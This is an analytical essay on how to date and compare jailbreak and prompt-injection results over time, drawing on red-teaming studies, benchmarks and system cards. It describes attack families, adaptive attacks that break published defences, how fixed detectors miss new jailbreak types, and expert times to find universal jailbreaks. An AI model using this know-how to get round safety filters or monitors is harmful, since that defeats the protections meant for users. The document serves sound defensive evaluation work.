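Anyone who tabulates results by period has to state which date the table uses: when the attack first appeared, when the developer last updated the target system, or when the testers ran the test. Suppose an attack first appeared in March 2024, a developer finished training a model in June 2025, and testers ran the attack on it in May 2026. Listing the result under "2026" would correctly date the test, but a reader might think the attack was new.

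An attack's vintage is the date of the attack itself, which matters because it limits what the developer could have known. A developer can train a model to refuse a 2024 attack or add that attack to a filter, but can only hope that existing defences generalise to attacks nobody has built yet.

Parts of the target system may have different dates. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, note that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest attacks. Developers can update a separate filter much more often, and the researchers retrained theirs every week. Two tests of the same model a month apart may therefore involve different defences.

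### Why age, vintage and test date are hard to separate

Attack age is the time between an attack's first appearance and the test, so

attack date + attack age = test date

Researchers who study populations have the same problem, because year of birth plus age gives the calendar year. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* defines the effects they try to separate. Age effects are changes as people get older, such as declining heart function. Period effects are changes over calendar time, such as a rise in deaths during a war. Cohort effects are differences between generations that neither age nor calendar time explains. For jailbreaks, the equivalents would be:

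- an age effect, if attacks lose force as they circulate and developers learn to block them;
- a period effect, if defences in general get better or worse between test dates;
- a vintage effect, if attacks from later years are stronger or weaker from the start.

Suppose testers run all known attacks on the leading model every year. Each attack's success rate falls by 10 percentage points from one year's test to the next. Within any one test, attacks score 15 points higher for each year later that they appeared. At least three explanations fit these results equally well:

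| Explanation | Change per year of attack age | Change per year of test date | Change per year of vintage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers and defenders both improve | 0 | −10 | +15 |
| Attacks wear out, and attackers improve | −10 | 0 | +5 |
| Attacks wear out, and defences get worse | −15 | +5 | 0 |

More tests of the same kind wouldn't settle which is right. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* gives the general rule that adding any amount to the yearly age and cohort effects and subtracting the same amount from the yearly period effect leaves the fit unchanged.

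Researchers can force an answer by assuming, for example, that one effect is zero, but that assumption may determine the result. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* describes a study of childhood disorders that relied on such an assumption. A critic pointed out that the study's method could as easily have produced the opposite conclusion.

The problem affects only steady trends. According to *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019), statisticians have known since at least 1983 that they can estimate departures from a straight line without extra assumptions. If success rates for every vintage had fallen slowly for years and then dropped sharply in the 2026 test, the sharp drop would be an effect of the test date, whatever explained the slow decline.

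Testers can also run a 2026 attack on a 2024 model that someone has kept unchanged, whereas demographers can't send people born in 2000 to grow up in 1950. The test date shouldn't matter on a frozen system, so an attack that worked before should still work.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that attacks remain about as effective while their targets stay the same. The researchers rebuilt 30 attacks published between October 2023 and December 2025 and matched each paper's original conditions as closely as they could, almost always with GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the target. Success rates averaged 0.26 points above the published ones, although individual attacks ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. The average is slightly inflated because the researchers made a second attempt at rebuilding attacks that fell more than 10 points short.

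Freezing models does not remove the whole problem, because an attack's date and a model's release date also determine the time between them. If an old attack fails on a new model, the dates alone can't show whether the developer trained against that attack or made the model safer in general. To separate these explanations, a team could build 40 attacks, give 20 chosen at random to developers and keep the rest private. If the disclosed attacks later did much worse on new models than the private ones, exposure would be the likely reason.

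*The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) objects more fundamentally to the assumption that age, period and cohort have independent effects that add up. It argues that what researchers call a cohort effect is largely an interaction between age and period. The same could be true of jailbreaks. A new filter might stop old, widely copied attacks but barely affect recent ones, and then the filter's date would have no single effect to estimate. This is a reason to publish the table itself, whether or not someone also fits a model to it.

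### Reading a table of vintages

Suppose testers in late 2026 run attacks from three years on two models and get these success rates:

| Attack vintage | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8% | 1% |
| 2025 | 35% | 6% |
| 2026 | 60% | 45% |

The newer model is safer against every vintage, so a company choosing between the two in late 2026 should prefer it.

Comparing each model with the attacks of its own year shows instead whether developers are keeping up with attackers. Measured this way, the rate rose from 35% to 45%, so users of a new model were more exposed to current attacks in 2026 than in 2025. Attacks improved more than the model did. Moving to 2026 attacks raises the older model's rate by 25 points, from 35% to 60%, and switching to the newer model then lowers it by 15 points, to 45%.

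The 2025 model's column matters to a company that plans to keep using that model. Its attack success rate is 35% for 2025 attacks and 60% for 2026 attacks. The 8% for 2024 attacks is harder to interpret, since the developer may have learned to block them or they may never have been strong. If they were run on a 2024 model, a high success rate would show that they had once worked.

A benchmark that stopped adding attacks in 2025 would show a much larger improvement. If the 2024 and 2025 attacks are weighted equally, the average falls from 21.5% to 3.5% between the two models, a reduction of 84%. Against 2026 attacks, the reduction is only 25%.

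Grouping attacks by whole year is also too coarse for the 45% figure. If the developer last updated the 2026 model in June, attacks from January to May could have influenced its defences. Suppose half of the 2026 attacks came before the update and succeed 10% of the time, while the other half came after it and succeed 80% of the time. The average is 45%, but 80% is a better estimate of how often new attacks will succeed.

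*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the results of 11 attack methods, ordered by publication date, on 12 Llama and GPT models, ordered by release date. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. But with only 11 attacks, very few represent each date, so a difference between vintages could be due to a difference between attack families.

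Individual attacks can differ widely from any trend. When Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, the average success rate was 29.5%, but one attack from October 2024 succeeded 78% of the time and one from June 2025 never succeeded. The average for a vintage could therefore depend heavily on which attacks are included.

Comparing reports from different years is less reliable than comparing models within one table. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 19.8 points in an early version of the MLCommons benchmark and by 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the smaller increase as direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

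### What it means when an old attack fails

In the example, attacks from 2024 succeed only 1% of the time on the 2026 model. The developer may have blocked their exact text, or may have fixed the weakness they exploit, so that new versions fail too. The model may also be unable to follow the attacks. Only fixing the weakness gives much protection against the next attack of the same kind.

When Timm and colleagues assembled FAR.AI's building blocks, they adapted most published prompts instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have patched the exact texts that circulate widely. They argue that the underlying mechanism carries over to new wording. If they are right, a benchmark of copied prompts could mostly measure how diligently a developer collects public jailbreaks.

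A tester can narrow down the cause with two more runs, one that rewords the attack but keeps its mechanism and one that puts a harmless request in the same form.

| Original attack | New wording | Harmless request in the same form | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Model answers | Exact text blocked |
| Fails | Fails | Model answers | Mechanism closed, at least for the wordings tried |
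| Fails | Fails | Model is confused | Model can't follow the attack |
| Fails | Fails | Model refuses | Model rejects the form itself |

The harmless request would have been useful in the MLCommons benchmark, where three of the five large models gave unsafe responses less often under attack than when given the same requests in plain form. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to interpret the attacks or recognised them as jailbreaks, or that the judge may have failed to read disguised replies, but their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Huang and colleagues also found that attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models because those models couldn't follow complex instructions. An old attack that fails for this reason is still worth keeping for tests of more capable models.

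An old attack can also seem to have weakened when only the method of testing has changed. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates. They point to differences in success criteria and judges, but also note that some of the attacks are several years old and that attacks tuned to one model may transfer poorly to others. Huang and colleagues found large drops from published rates for some attacks that rewrite the request, because the rewritten version had drifted from the original and the target was no longer answering the harmful question.

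An old attack may also fail on a new model because testers rebuilt it poorly. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as a guide. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. Before crediting a new model with resisting an old attack, testers should therefore check that their version still works on the original target under the new judge.

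*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) shows how quickly results can change and how hard the change is to explain. The researchers ran their main tests in May 2026 and later repeated them on GPT-5.6 Sol, where four earlier attacks scored 0% on a set of 50 requests. The study's new attack succeeded much less often than before but still worked on some requests, even though the researchers had disclosed it and developers had updated their models. Some of the failed attacks never reached the model, which suggests that a filter stopped them. The result doesn't show whether that filter recognised particular texts or the general mechanism behind them.

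### Attacks made for the defence

Testing a defence against old attacks shows little about how it would fare against an attacker who studies it and designs an attack for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using static attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

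A benchmark's static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against two defences that add instructions to the prompt, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against a model trained to resist prompt injection rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The most resistant of four detectors let through 71% of adaptive attacks. More than 500 people took part in a red-teaming contest, and as a group they succeeded in every scenario tested.

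These gaps reflect more than the attacks' vintage. The adaptive attacks were newer than the static ones, but they also used feedback from the target and far more computing power. Nasr and colleagues aimed to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, and they warn that their rates aren't necessarily comparable between defences. An attack developed in the same month against a different defence would better test the effect of newness alone.

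Later studies mostly support the finding, but the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the 12 defences on a small open model. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the defences that did best against static attacks. That is well below most of the 2025 figures, though the model and the attacks were different.

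In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget. A current model can therefore do much better than 2025 defences, but its result still depends heavily on how long the attacker keeps trying.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups intended to stop a model from leaking secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each response before delivery, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. This result may not carry over to jailbreaks in general, because a program can search for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise harmful advice.

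Other newer defences control what an AI agent is allowed to do, whatever text it reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) proposes testing these defences with an attacker who knows the rules they enforce, and describes their resistance to a strong attack of this kind as unknown.

### Testing only on later attacks

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) require every sample in a malware detector's training data to be strictly older than every sample in its test, so that old samples don't inflate its score. They applied the rule to 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They scored detectors by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that the detector flags.

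| Training and test data | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Dates mixed at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Much malware is a variation on earlier malware, so a detector that has seen one member of a group of variants can often recognise the others. Mixing the dates puts some members of nearly every group into the training data, whereas a detector in real use will meet groups it has never seen. Pendlebury and colleagues accept that detecting old malware is important, but they expect any reasonable detector to do it well.

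The rule also changed the detectors' ranking. A third detector did about as well as the first when the dates were mixed, but it had the best average over the two later years, at 0.64. The first detector was better for the first few months, so the choice between them depended on how long a user would go without retraining. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

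For jailbreaks, the equivalent rule would be to test a system only on attacks that appeared after its last update. The 60% figure in the table of vintages qualifies because it pairs 2026 attacks with a 2025 model, provided the developer hasn't updated the model's filters since. The 45% figure qualifies only for attacks that came after the newer model's last update. A fair comparison of the two models would use attacks newer than both, but testers would have to wait for those attacks to appear, and the developers might change their filters in the meantime.

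The malware study and the work on adaptive attacks measure different risks. Most of the later apps in the malware study were presumably not written to defeat those particular detectors, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.58 shows how a defence weakens over time under ordinary change. Nasr and colleagues estimated what happens when someone tries to break a specific defence. A defence could do well on the first test and badly on the second, so a developer would need to run both.

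### Attacks that are hard to date

Private attacks have at least two possible dates. Suppose a researcher builds an attack in January 2025 and reports it to a developer in March. The developer updates the model in June, and the researcher publishes the attack in September. Going by the publication date, the attack is newer than the model, although the developer had three months to prepare for it. A test of whether defences generalise should use the date when the developer could first have learned of the attack. The publication date is more relevant to how many people could have used the attack. Readers can't always work out either date. Maple and colleagues, for example, keep the identities of the MLCommons attacks secret.

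Even public attacks may have no clear first date. Piet and colleagues took many of theirs from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. An archived copy shows that an attack existed by a certain day, but someone may have written it much earlier. The researchers also used the votes to estimate how popular each attack was on a given day, because a jailbreak becomes widely used some time after its discovery and could do most of its harm months later.

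An attack's recorded date can change after the test if an older post turns up from someone who found the same attack independently. If testers then move the attack from 2026 to 2024, the results for both years change even though the models haven't. Keeping the original date alongside the corrected one would let readers see why.

The most common difficulty in dating attacks is probably an old mechanism in new wording. Timm and colleagues might write a new role-play prompt in 2026 based on an idea that had circulated since 2023. If it works, dating it by its wording suggests that the developer has fallen behind new attacks, while dating it by its mechanism suggests that the developer has left a known weakness open for three years. Recording both dates would let readers distinguish these two problems. Combined attacks also need both dates, since a combination can be new even if every part of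 it is old.

An adaptive attack has no single date. The testers create its prompts during the test, but the procedure may be years old, and the model that writes the prompts may be recent. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found that the attacking model's strength affects the results, so a procedure from 2023 can become more effective when testers run it with a stronger model. Franco's comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had this problem, because the attacking model changed between the two tests. A report on an adaptive attack should therefore name the attacking model and give the dates of both the procedure and the test.

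## How the mix of attacks changes over time

An aggregate attack success rate can rise from one year to the next because attackers have moved to attacks that work more often, or because the attacks they already used have started to work better. The two changes can also pull in opposite directions. Suppose a company records the attacks on its assistant for two years and sorts them into two families:

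| | Share, year 1 | Success rate, year 1 | Share, year 2 | Success rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 80% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Adaptive | 20% | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| All attacks | 100% | 16% | 100% | 20% |

The assistant got safer against both families, yet the aggregate rate rose by four points.

### Splitting the change in two

Like the earlier gap between Systems A and B, this change is due partly to the family rates and partly to the mix, and the size of each part depends on which year's mix the calculation uses. With year 1's mix, the lower family rates account for −6 points and the new mix for +10. With year 2's mix, the figures are −8 and +12.

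In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa proposed a method that removes this choice by averaging the two years. If w_f and p_f are the share and success rate of family f in year 1, and w′_f and p′_f are those in year 2, then

change in aggregate = Σ ½(w_f + w′_f) × (p′_f − p_f) + Σ ½(p_f + p′_f) × (w′_f − w_f)

The first sum is the rate effect and the second is the mix effect. In the example,

rate effect = 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × (−10) = −7 points

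mix effect = 7.5 × (−0.4) + 35 × 0.4 = +11 points

The fall in the family rates alone would have lowered the aggregate by seven points, but the move to adaptive attacks raised it by more. As the filter example showed, the company's own defences may have caused some of that move, so the mix effect may be partly within its control.

The mix effect is meaningful only as a total, because when one family's share falls, another's must rise. Role-play's part of the effect is −3 points and the adaptive attacks' part is +14, but the −3 does not mean that the decline of role-play made the company three points safer.

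The formula also needs each family's success rate in both years, but a new family has no measured rate for year 1. Suppose a third family appears in year 2, makes up 10% of attacks and succeeds half the time, adding five points to that year's aggregate. The formula assigns all five points to the mix effect if the new attacks would have worked equally well in year 1, and 2.5 points to each effect if they would never have worked then. Testers can find the missing rate by running the new attacks on a saved copy of the year 1 system.

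### A year of jailbreaks in circulation

Calculating a mix effect for real use requires knowing which attacks people send and how that changes. Model providers have this information in their logs, but privacy restrictions keep it from outside researchers. Piet and colleagues therefore built a substitute from public sources. Their dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests, all dated between February and December 2023.

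About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from the voting site JailbreakChat. The researchers collected 188 archived copies of the site, found 76 suitable prompts and simulated which ones people would have used each day. They drew ten prompts for each day, with each draw equally likely to represent a novice or an experienced user. Novices chose prompts in proportion to their net votes, since popular prompts are the easiest to find. Experienced users chose in proportion to how fast a prompt's votes were rising.

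The other 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from forums such as Reddit and Discord. The researchers relabelled much of it by hand because many entries were stories written for one purpose, not reusable jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks in both sources had a blank for the harmful request, which the researchers filled with randomly chosen requests. They took the ordinary requests from WildChat, a public record of conversations with chatbots, after finding 54 jailbreaks among them.

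Piet and colleagues then trained a small language model on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks, and left it unchanged. With the detector set to flag 0.1% of ordinary requests by mistake, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

An unchanged detector classifies the same prompt the same way in March and December. The harmful requests were random, so they shouldn't have become harder to detect. The rise must therefore come from a change in the jailbreak prompts. How much of it counts as a mix effect depends on how finely the report divides the attacks. If each prompt is its own family, the whole rise is a mix effect. But if all role-play prompts form one family, and December's differ from March's, much of the rise will appear as a rate effect for role-play, even though the detector stayed the same.

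The miss rate also differs from an attack success rate, because a jailbreak that gets past the detector still has to work on the model. The small model the researchers used gave no harmful response to 43% of the jailbreaks that their best detector missed.

Each week, the researchers had that detector label the new prompts, added them to its training data with those labels, and retrained it. Over the nine months, this reduced the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with correct human labels did no better. The method works because most new jailbreaks resemble earlier ones closely enough for the detector to recognise them, and each one it recognises helps it recognise the next variation.

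A poor start can spoil this process. When the researchers gave the detector only one week of human-labelled data and retrained it monthly, it missed 4.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 4.5% for a detector that they never retrained. (Both figures allow a higher false positive rate of 0.3%.)

Retraining also helps little against a new family. The researchers tried two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from their data. Among the prompts that drew harmful responses, the retrained detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A second method caught 51% and 79%. It separates a suspected jailbreak from its request, attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests and checks whether a model answers them. Because it tests what a prompt does, unfamiliar prompts are less of a problem. However, it did worse than the retrained detector on the main dataset. At a false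 positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that drew harmful responses, while the retrained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks.

The overall miss rate would barely rise if a detector failed on a new attack family that was still rare. If the detector misses 90% of a family that makes up 1% of attacks, those misses add only 0.9 percentage points to the overall rate. A separate row for the family would show the problem immediately if testers had enough examples to measure its miss rate.

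This is useful evidence that a fixed defence can become less effective within months, but weak evidence about how fast the mix changes today. The data are from 2023 and cover only reusable, human-written jailbreaks that work in a single message. Piet and colleagues accept that longer conversations and attacks written for one request may change differently. They also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it.

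The simulation itself may have made the change look gradual. About half of the daily draws followed accumulated votes, which tend to change slowly, whereas a real attacker might abandon a blocked prompt the same day. The 3,000 samples also came from only 76 prompts, so changes in the popularity of a few could account for much of the trend.

### The same attacks, tested again

When testers repeat the same attacks in the same proportions, they remove the mix effect, so any change in the result is a rate effect. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the comparison of 17 jailbreak methods discussed earlier, did this with 12 of the methods, running them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024.

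Most of the change on GPT-3.5 came on 16 February, when the model's name began to point to a newer version. Every attack except iterative rewriting then became less successful. The update stopped the hand-written prompts and most of the attacks that disguise the request, but tree search and an attack that automatically varies known templates became only slightly less successful. GPT-4's name pointed to the same version throughout, and only two attacks on it declined, both slightly.

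A single column for 2024 would average the results from before and after the GPT-3.5 update and describe neither version. A report by period should therefore give both the model version and the test date. Even that may not be enough, because the GPT-3.5 results still fluctuated slightly after February. Chu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI kept making small, unannounced changes, although some variation between repeated tests is normal.

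Another of their experiments suggests why the hand-written prompts stopped working first. They put a small detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, in front of nine models, and the average success rate of all three hand-written prompts fell to zero. The rate for an automated attack that starts from a fixed template fell from 87% to zero. Iterative rewriting fell only from 64% to 56%, and tree search from 65% to 59%. Prompts based on a few well-known templates look alike, so a detector that recognises some of them will probably recognise the rest.

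Attackers who notice that templates no longer work have a reason to switch to attack families that still work. A rate effect in one period could therefore cause a mix effect in the next, and a test that repeats the same attacks in the same proportions would not detect it.

These are old models, and the test used the 160 requests whose harmfulness Chouldechova and colleagues disputed. More recently, Timm and colleagues ran FAR.AI's tests on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. Of the attacks their experienced tester assembled, 10 were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar number of universal jailbreaks or more. The random search also found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 overall.

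The random search's total alone suggests that Grok became less secure, but it doesn't show the improvement in biology. The size of that improvement is uncertain because an attack counts as universal only if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in a domain. If the success rates of ten attacks fell from 80% to 70%, the count would drop by ten, just as it would if those attacks had stopped working altogether.

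The count also can't show progress when it is already zero for the older model. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and none on the newer Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Franco's study, which counted individual successes, found a difference between the two Claude models.

### How long an expert needs

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as developers learn to block them. Evaluators can instead let experts use any attack they choose and record how long they take to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives these times for two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

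The expert broke the first model in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second model took longer, and the expert had to develop a new attack. The 10 minutes therefore measure how quickly the expert could find and apply existing work. If the new attack became public and the developer didn't fix the weakness, someone might also break the second model in minutes.

Luck affects these times too. Suppose two models are equally hard to break, and an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of searching. The probability that one search takes at least r times as long as the other is

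2 / (1 + r)

If two models were equally hard to break, one search would still take at least twice as long as the other about two-thirds of the time, but a 40-fold gap would occur only about 5% of the time. The jump from 10 minutes to seven hours is therefore fairly good evidence that the second model was harder to break, even with only one search on each. A difference between five hours and seven would be almost no evidence of that.

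The time also depends heavily on the subject and the provider. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of the institute's red team, described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". An average over subjects could fall just because testers spent more of their effort outside biology, which would be another mix effect.

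Figures from 2026 concern cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours.

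The seven-hour result from 2025 and the six-hour result from 2026 cover different subjects, and the attackers have probably improved, so it would be a mistake to treat the two as a trend. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, the red team developed more sophisticated attacks. Automation also makes the hours harder to interpret, because an hour with an automated tool could achieve as much as many hours of writing prompts by hand. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of prompts to one unnamed system until the system gave a dangerous answer.

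Running the newest tools on an older model would help to separate the effect of better defences from that of better attackers. Suppose the institute needed six hours to break a 2025 model with its 2025 tools, and the same time to break a 2026 model with its 2026 tools. If the 2026 tools broke the 2025 model in 20 minutes, the defences had improved a great deal, even though the published time stayed the same.

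### When the benchmark changes too

MLCommons measures the effect of attacks with a figure it calls the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

A gap of zero means that the attacks made no difference on average, and a negative gap means that the system gave unsafe responses less often under attack. The gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the benchmark to 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues don't treat the fall as direct evidence of safer models, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

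The choice of systems alone could explain much of the fall. Version 1.0 tested three smaller systems, with up to 31 billion parameters, and five larger ones. The smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the figure for version 0.5. The average over all eight was 7.57, so the larger ones must have averaged about −0.5. MLCommons had aimed for five systems of each size, but it lost two of the ten when the company hosting them changed its service. With five of each and the same two averages, the overall gap would have been about 10 points.

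The mix of requests matters in a similar way. Plain requests about violent crime drew unsafe responses 1.56% of the time, and attacks raised the rate to 16.67%. For sexual content, the rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67% under attack. The gap between the two rates tended to be larger for subjects where systems nearly always refused plain requests, since the attacks had more refusals to overcome. It averaged 12.0 points for the five subjects with the largest gaps and 3.9 points for the other six. A new version could move the overall figure by several points just by including more requests on one subject.

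A new judge can change the gap even if it scores exactly the same responses. By the judge-error formula given earlier, if the judge's error rates are the same for plain requests and attacks,

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

With a judge that catches 95% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 18. With one that catches 84% and wrongly flags 10%, it would appear as 14.8. If a judge makes more mistakes on responses to attacks than on responses to plain requests, as seems likely, the measured gap could be larger or smaller than the true one.

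To find out how much each change contributed, MLCommons would need to run parts of the old version alongside the new one. Each of the four components can be old or new, which gives 16 combinations. The effect of replacing one component depends on which others have already changed, so the fairest calculation would average its effect over every order of replacement. Kitagawa's formula does this for two components. Running all 16 combinations would be expensive, but a few would be enough to answer the most useful questions. For example, running the complete version 0.5 test on the eight newer systems would show whether they resist the same attacks and requests better than the old systems did, under the same judge.

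The same problem will arise with version 1.1, for which MLCommons plans to test a wider range of systems, add attacks, draw requests from its private collection and redesign the judge. The average gap in version 1.1 will be comparable with the 7.57 points only if some of the same systems are also tested on version 1.0.

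## What benchmarks and system cards report now

Most public figures on jailbreaks and prompt injection come from independent benchmarks, which test several companies' models in the same way, or from system cards, which report developers' tests of their own models. Benchmarks are more likely to split results by kind of attack. Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards mostly split them by the number of attempts the attacker gets, whether extra safeguards are on, or surface (the setting in which the model works, such as chat, coding or a web browser). Few benchmarks or system cards date the attacks.

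### Benchmarks

Three academic benchmarks appeared in 2024. HarmBench tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences and gave a success rate for each pairing. JailbreakBench published the exact prompts behind its results, which lets researchers rerun an old attack on a newer model. StrongREJECT mainly addressed poor methods of judging whether a jailbreak had worked. Its scoring guide checks whether an answer is specific and convincing as well as whether the model refused.

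Newer models soon passed most of these tests. Before testing GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed every StrongREJECT example that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. This kind of filtering raises attack success rates. If 800 of a benchmark's 1,000 attacks fail against every model, a model vulnerable to 20 attacks has a success rate of 2% on the full set and 10% on the remaining 200. The models stay in the same order, because every rate rises fivefold. But the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, and the test can no longer show whether a later model is vulnerable to any of the removed attacks.

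On the filtered set, GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the judge and the rest to a real decline on some requests involving illegal activity. Splitting the results by subject located that decline, but identifying which attacks caused it would require splitting them by technique.

Among current benchmarks, MLCommons's comes closest to reporting results by attack family. MLCommons publishes an average for each attack category and each subject, along with the overall Resilience Gap. Because it keeps the attacks secret, readers can't date them or tell whether a developer had already trained against them. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives the cost of a universal jailbreak for each model and area of harm. It doesn't rank models by core strategy, but FAR.AI could calculate that ranking because it knows which blocks went into each variant.

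Developers also use outside benchmarks in their system cards. One is Agent Red Teaming, which Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, developed with the UK AI Security Institute. Its attacks come from an online arena where thousands of people try to hijack AI agents. The benchmark covers four kinds of damage: leaking confidential data, pursuing the attacker's goals, producing prohibited content, and taking prohibited actions such as unauthorised payments. These categories describe what the attacker wants, so they don't show which attack mechanism worked.

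Gray Swan keeps only attacks that have worked on several models. This makes comparisons between models fairer, because the test isn't built around one model's weaknesses. But it also leaves out attacks that work on only one model, which an attacker targeting that model could still use.

Anthropic reports results on this benchmark for indirect prompt injection in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same core model. With one attempt, attackers succeed 0.1% of the time against each of Mythos 5, the earlier Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. With 100 attempts, the rates are 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6%, respectively. If attempts were independent, one-attempt rates of about 0.05%, 0.06% and 0.10% would produce these results, so rounding may hide a twofold difference between the one-attempt rates.

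The larger differences at 100 attempts are uncertain too, because the test has only 19 scenarios. If each scenario counts equally, the whole gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 could come from a single scenario in which attacks nearly always succeeded against one model and never against the other.

Anthropic acknowledges that its models have scored at or near the maximum on this benchmark for several releases. It still reports the results for consistency and because it has found no good replacement that allows fair comparisons between developers. It has dropped the direct injection results that earlier cards included, to concentrate on attacks by third parties.

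### Anthropic's results by surface

Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 already differed sharply by surface. According to VentureBeat, prompt injection never succeeded in a coding setting, but it succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts in computer use, the graphical-interface test described earlier. A company choosing a coding assistant would therefore need different figures from a company choosing an office agent.

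The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covers coding, computer use and web browsing separately, and tests each with adaptive attacks. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". In the coding and computer use tests, Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, gets 200 attempts at each scenario. In the browser test, professional red-teamers get ten attempts at each scenario, and a program checks whether each attack worked.

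The figures below are for models using extended thinking, Anthropic's term for reasoning at length before acting. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Surface | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Mythos 5, safeguards on | Opus 4.8, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.41% (11 of 40) | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
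| Computer use | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 0.46% (3 of 14) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Browser | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 6.5% (25 of 129) | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.5% (5 of 129) |

Anthropic introduces its injection results by calling Fable 5 its most robust generally available model, saying it inherits the gains of Mythos 5. The coding and computer-use results support this. Mythos 5 does better than Opus 4.8 on both surfaces, with safeguards on or off, by attempts and by scenarios. In coding with safeguards on, the difference in scenarios (11 against 15) could be due to chance, but the difference in attempts is large.

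The browser results would lead to a different choice. With the safeguards Anthropic had deployed at the time, attacks succeeded 13 times as often on Mythos 5 as on Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 behaves like Mythos 5, as Anthropic assumes, a company buying a browser agent that month would have been safer with the older Opus 4.8.

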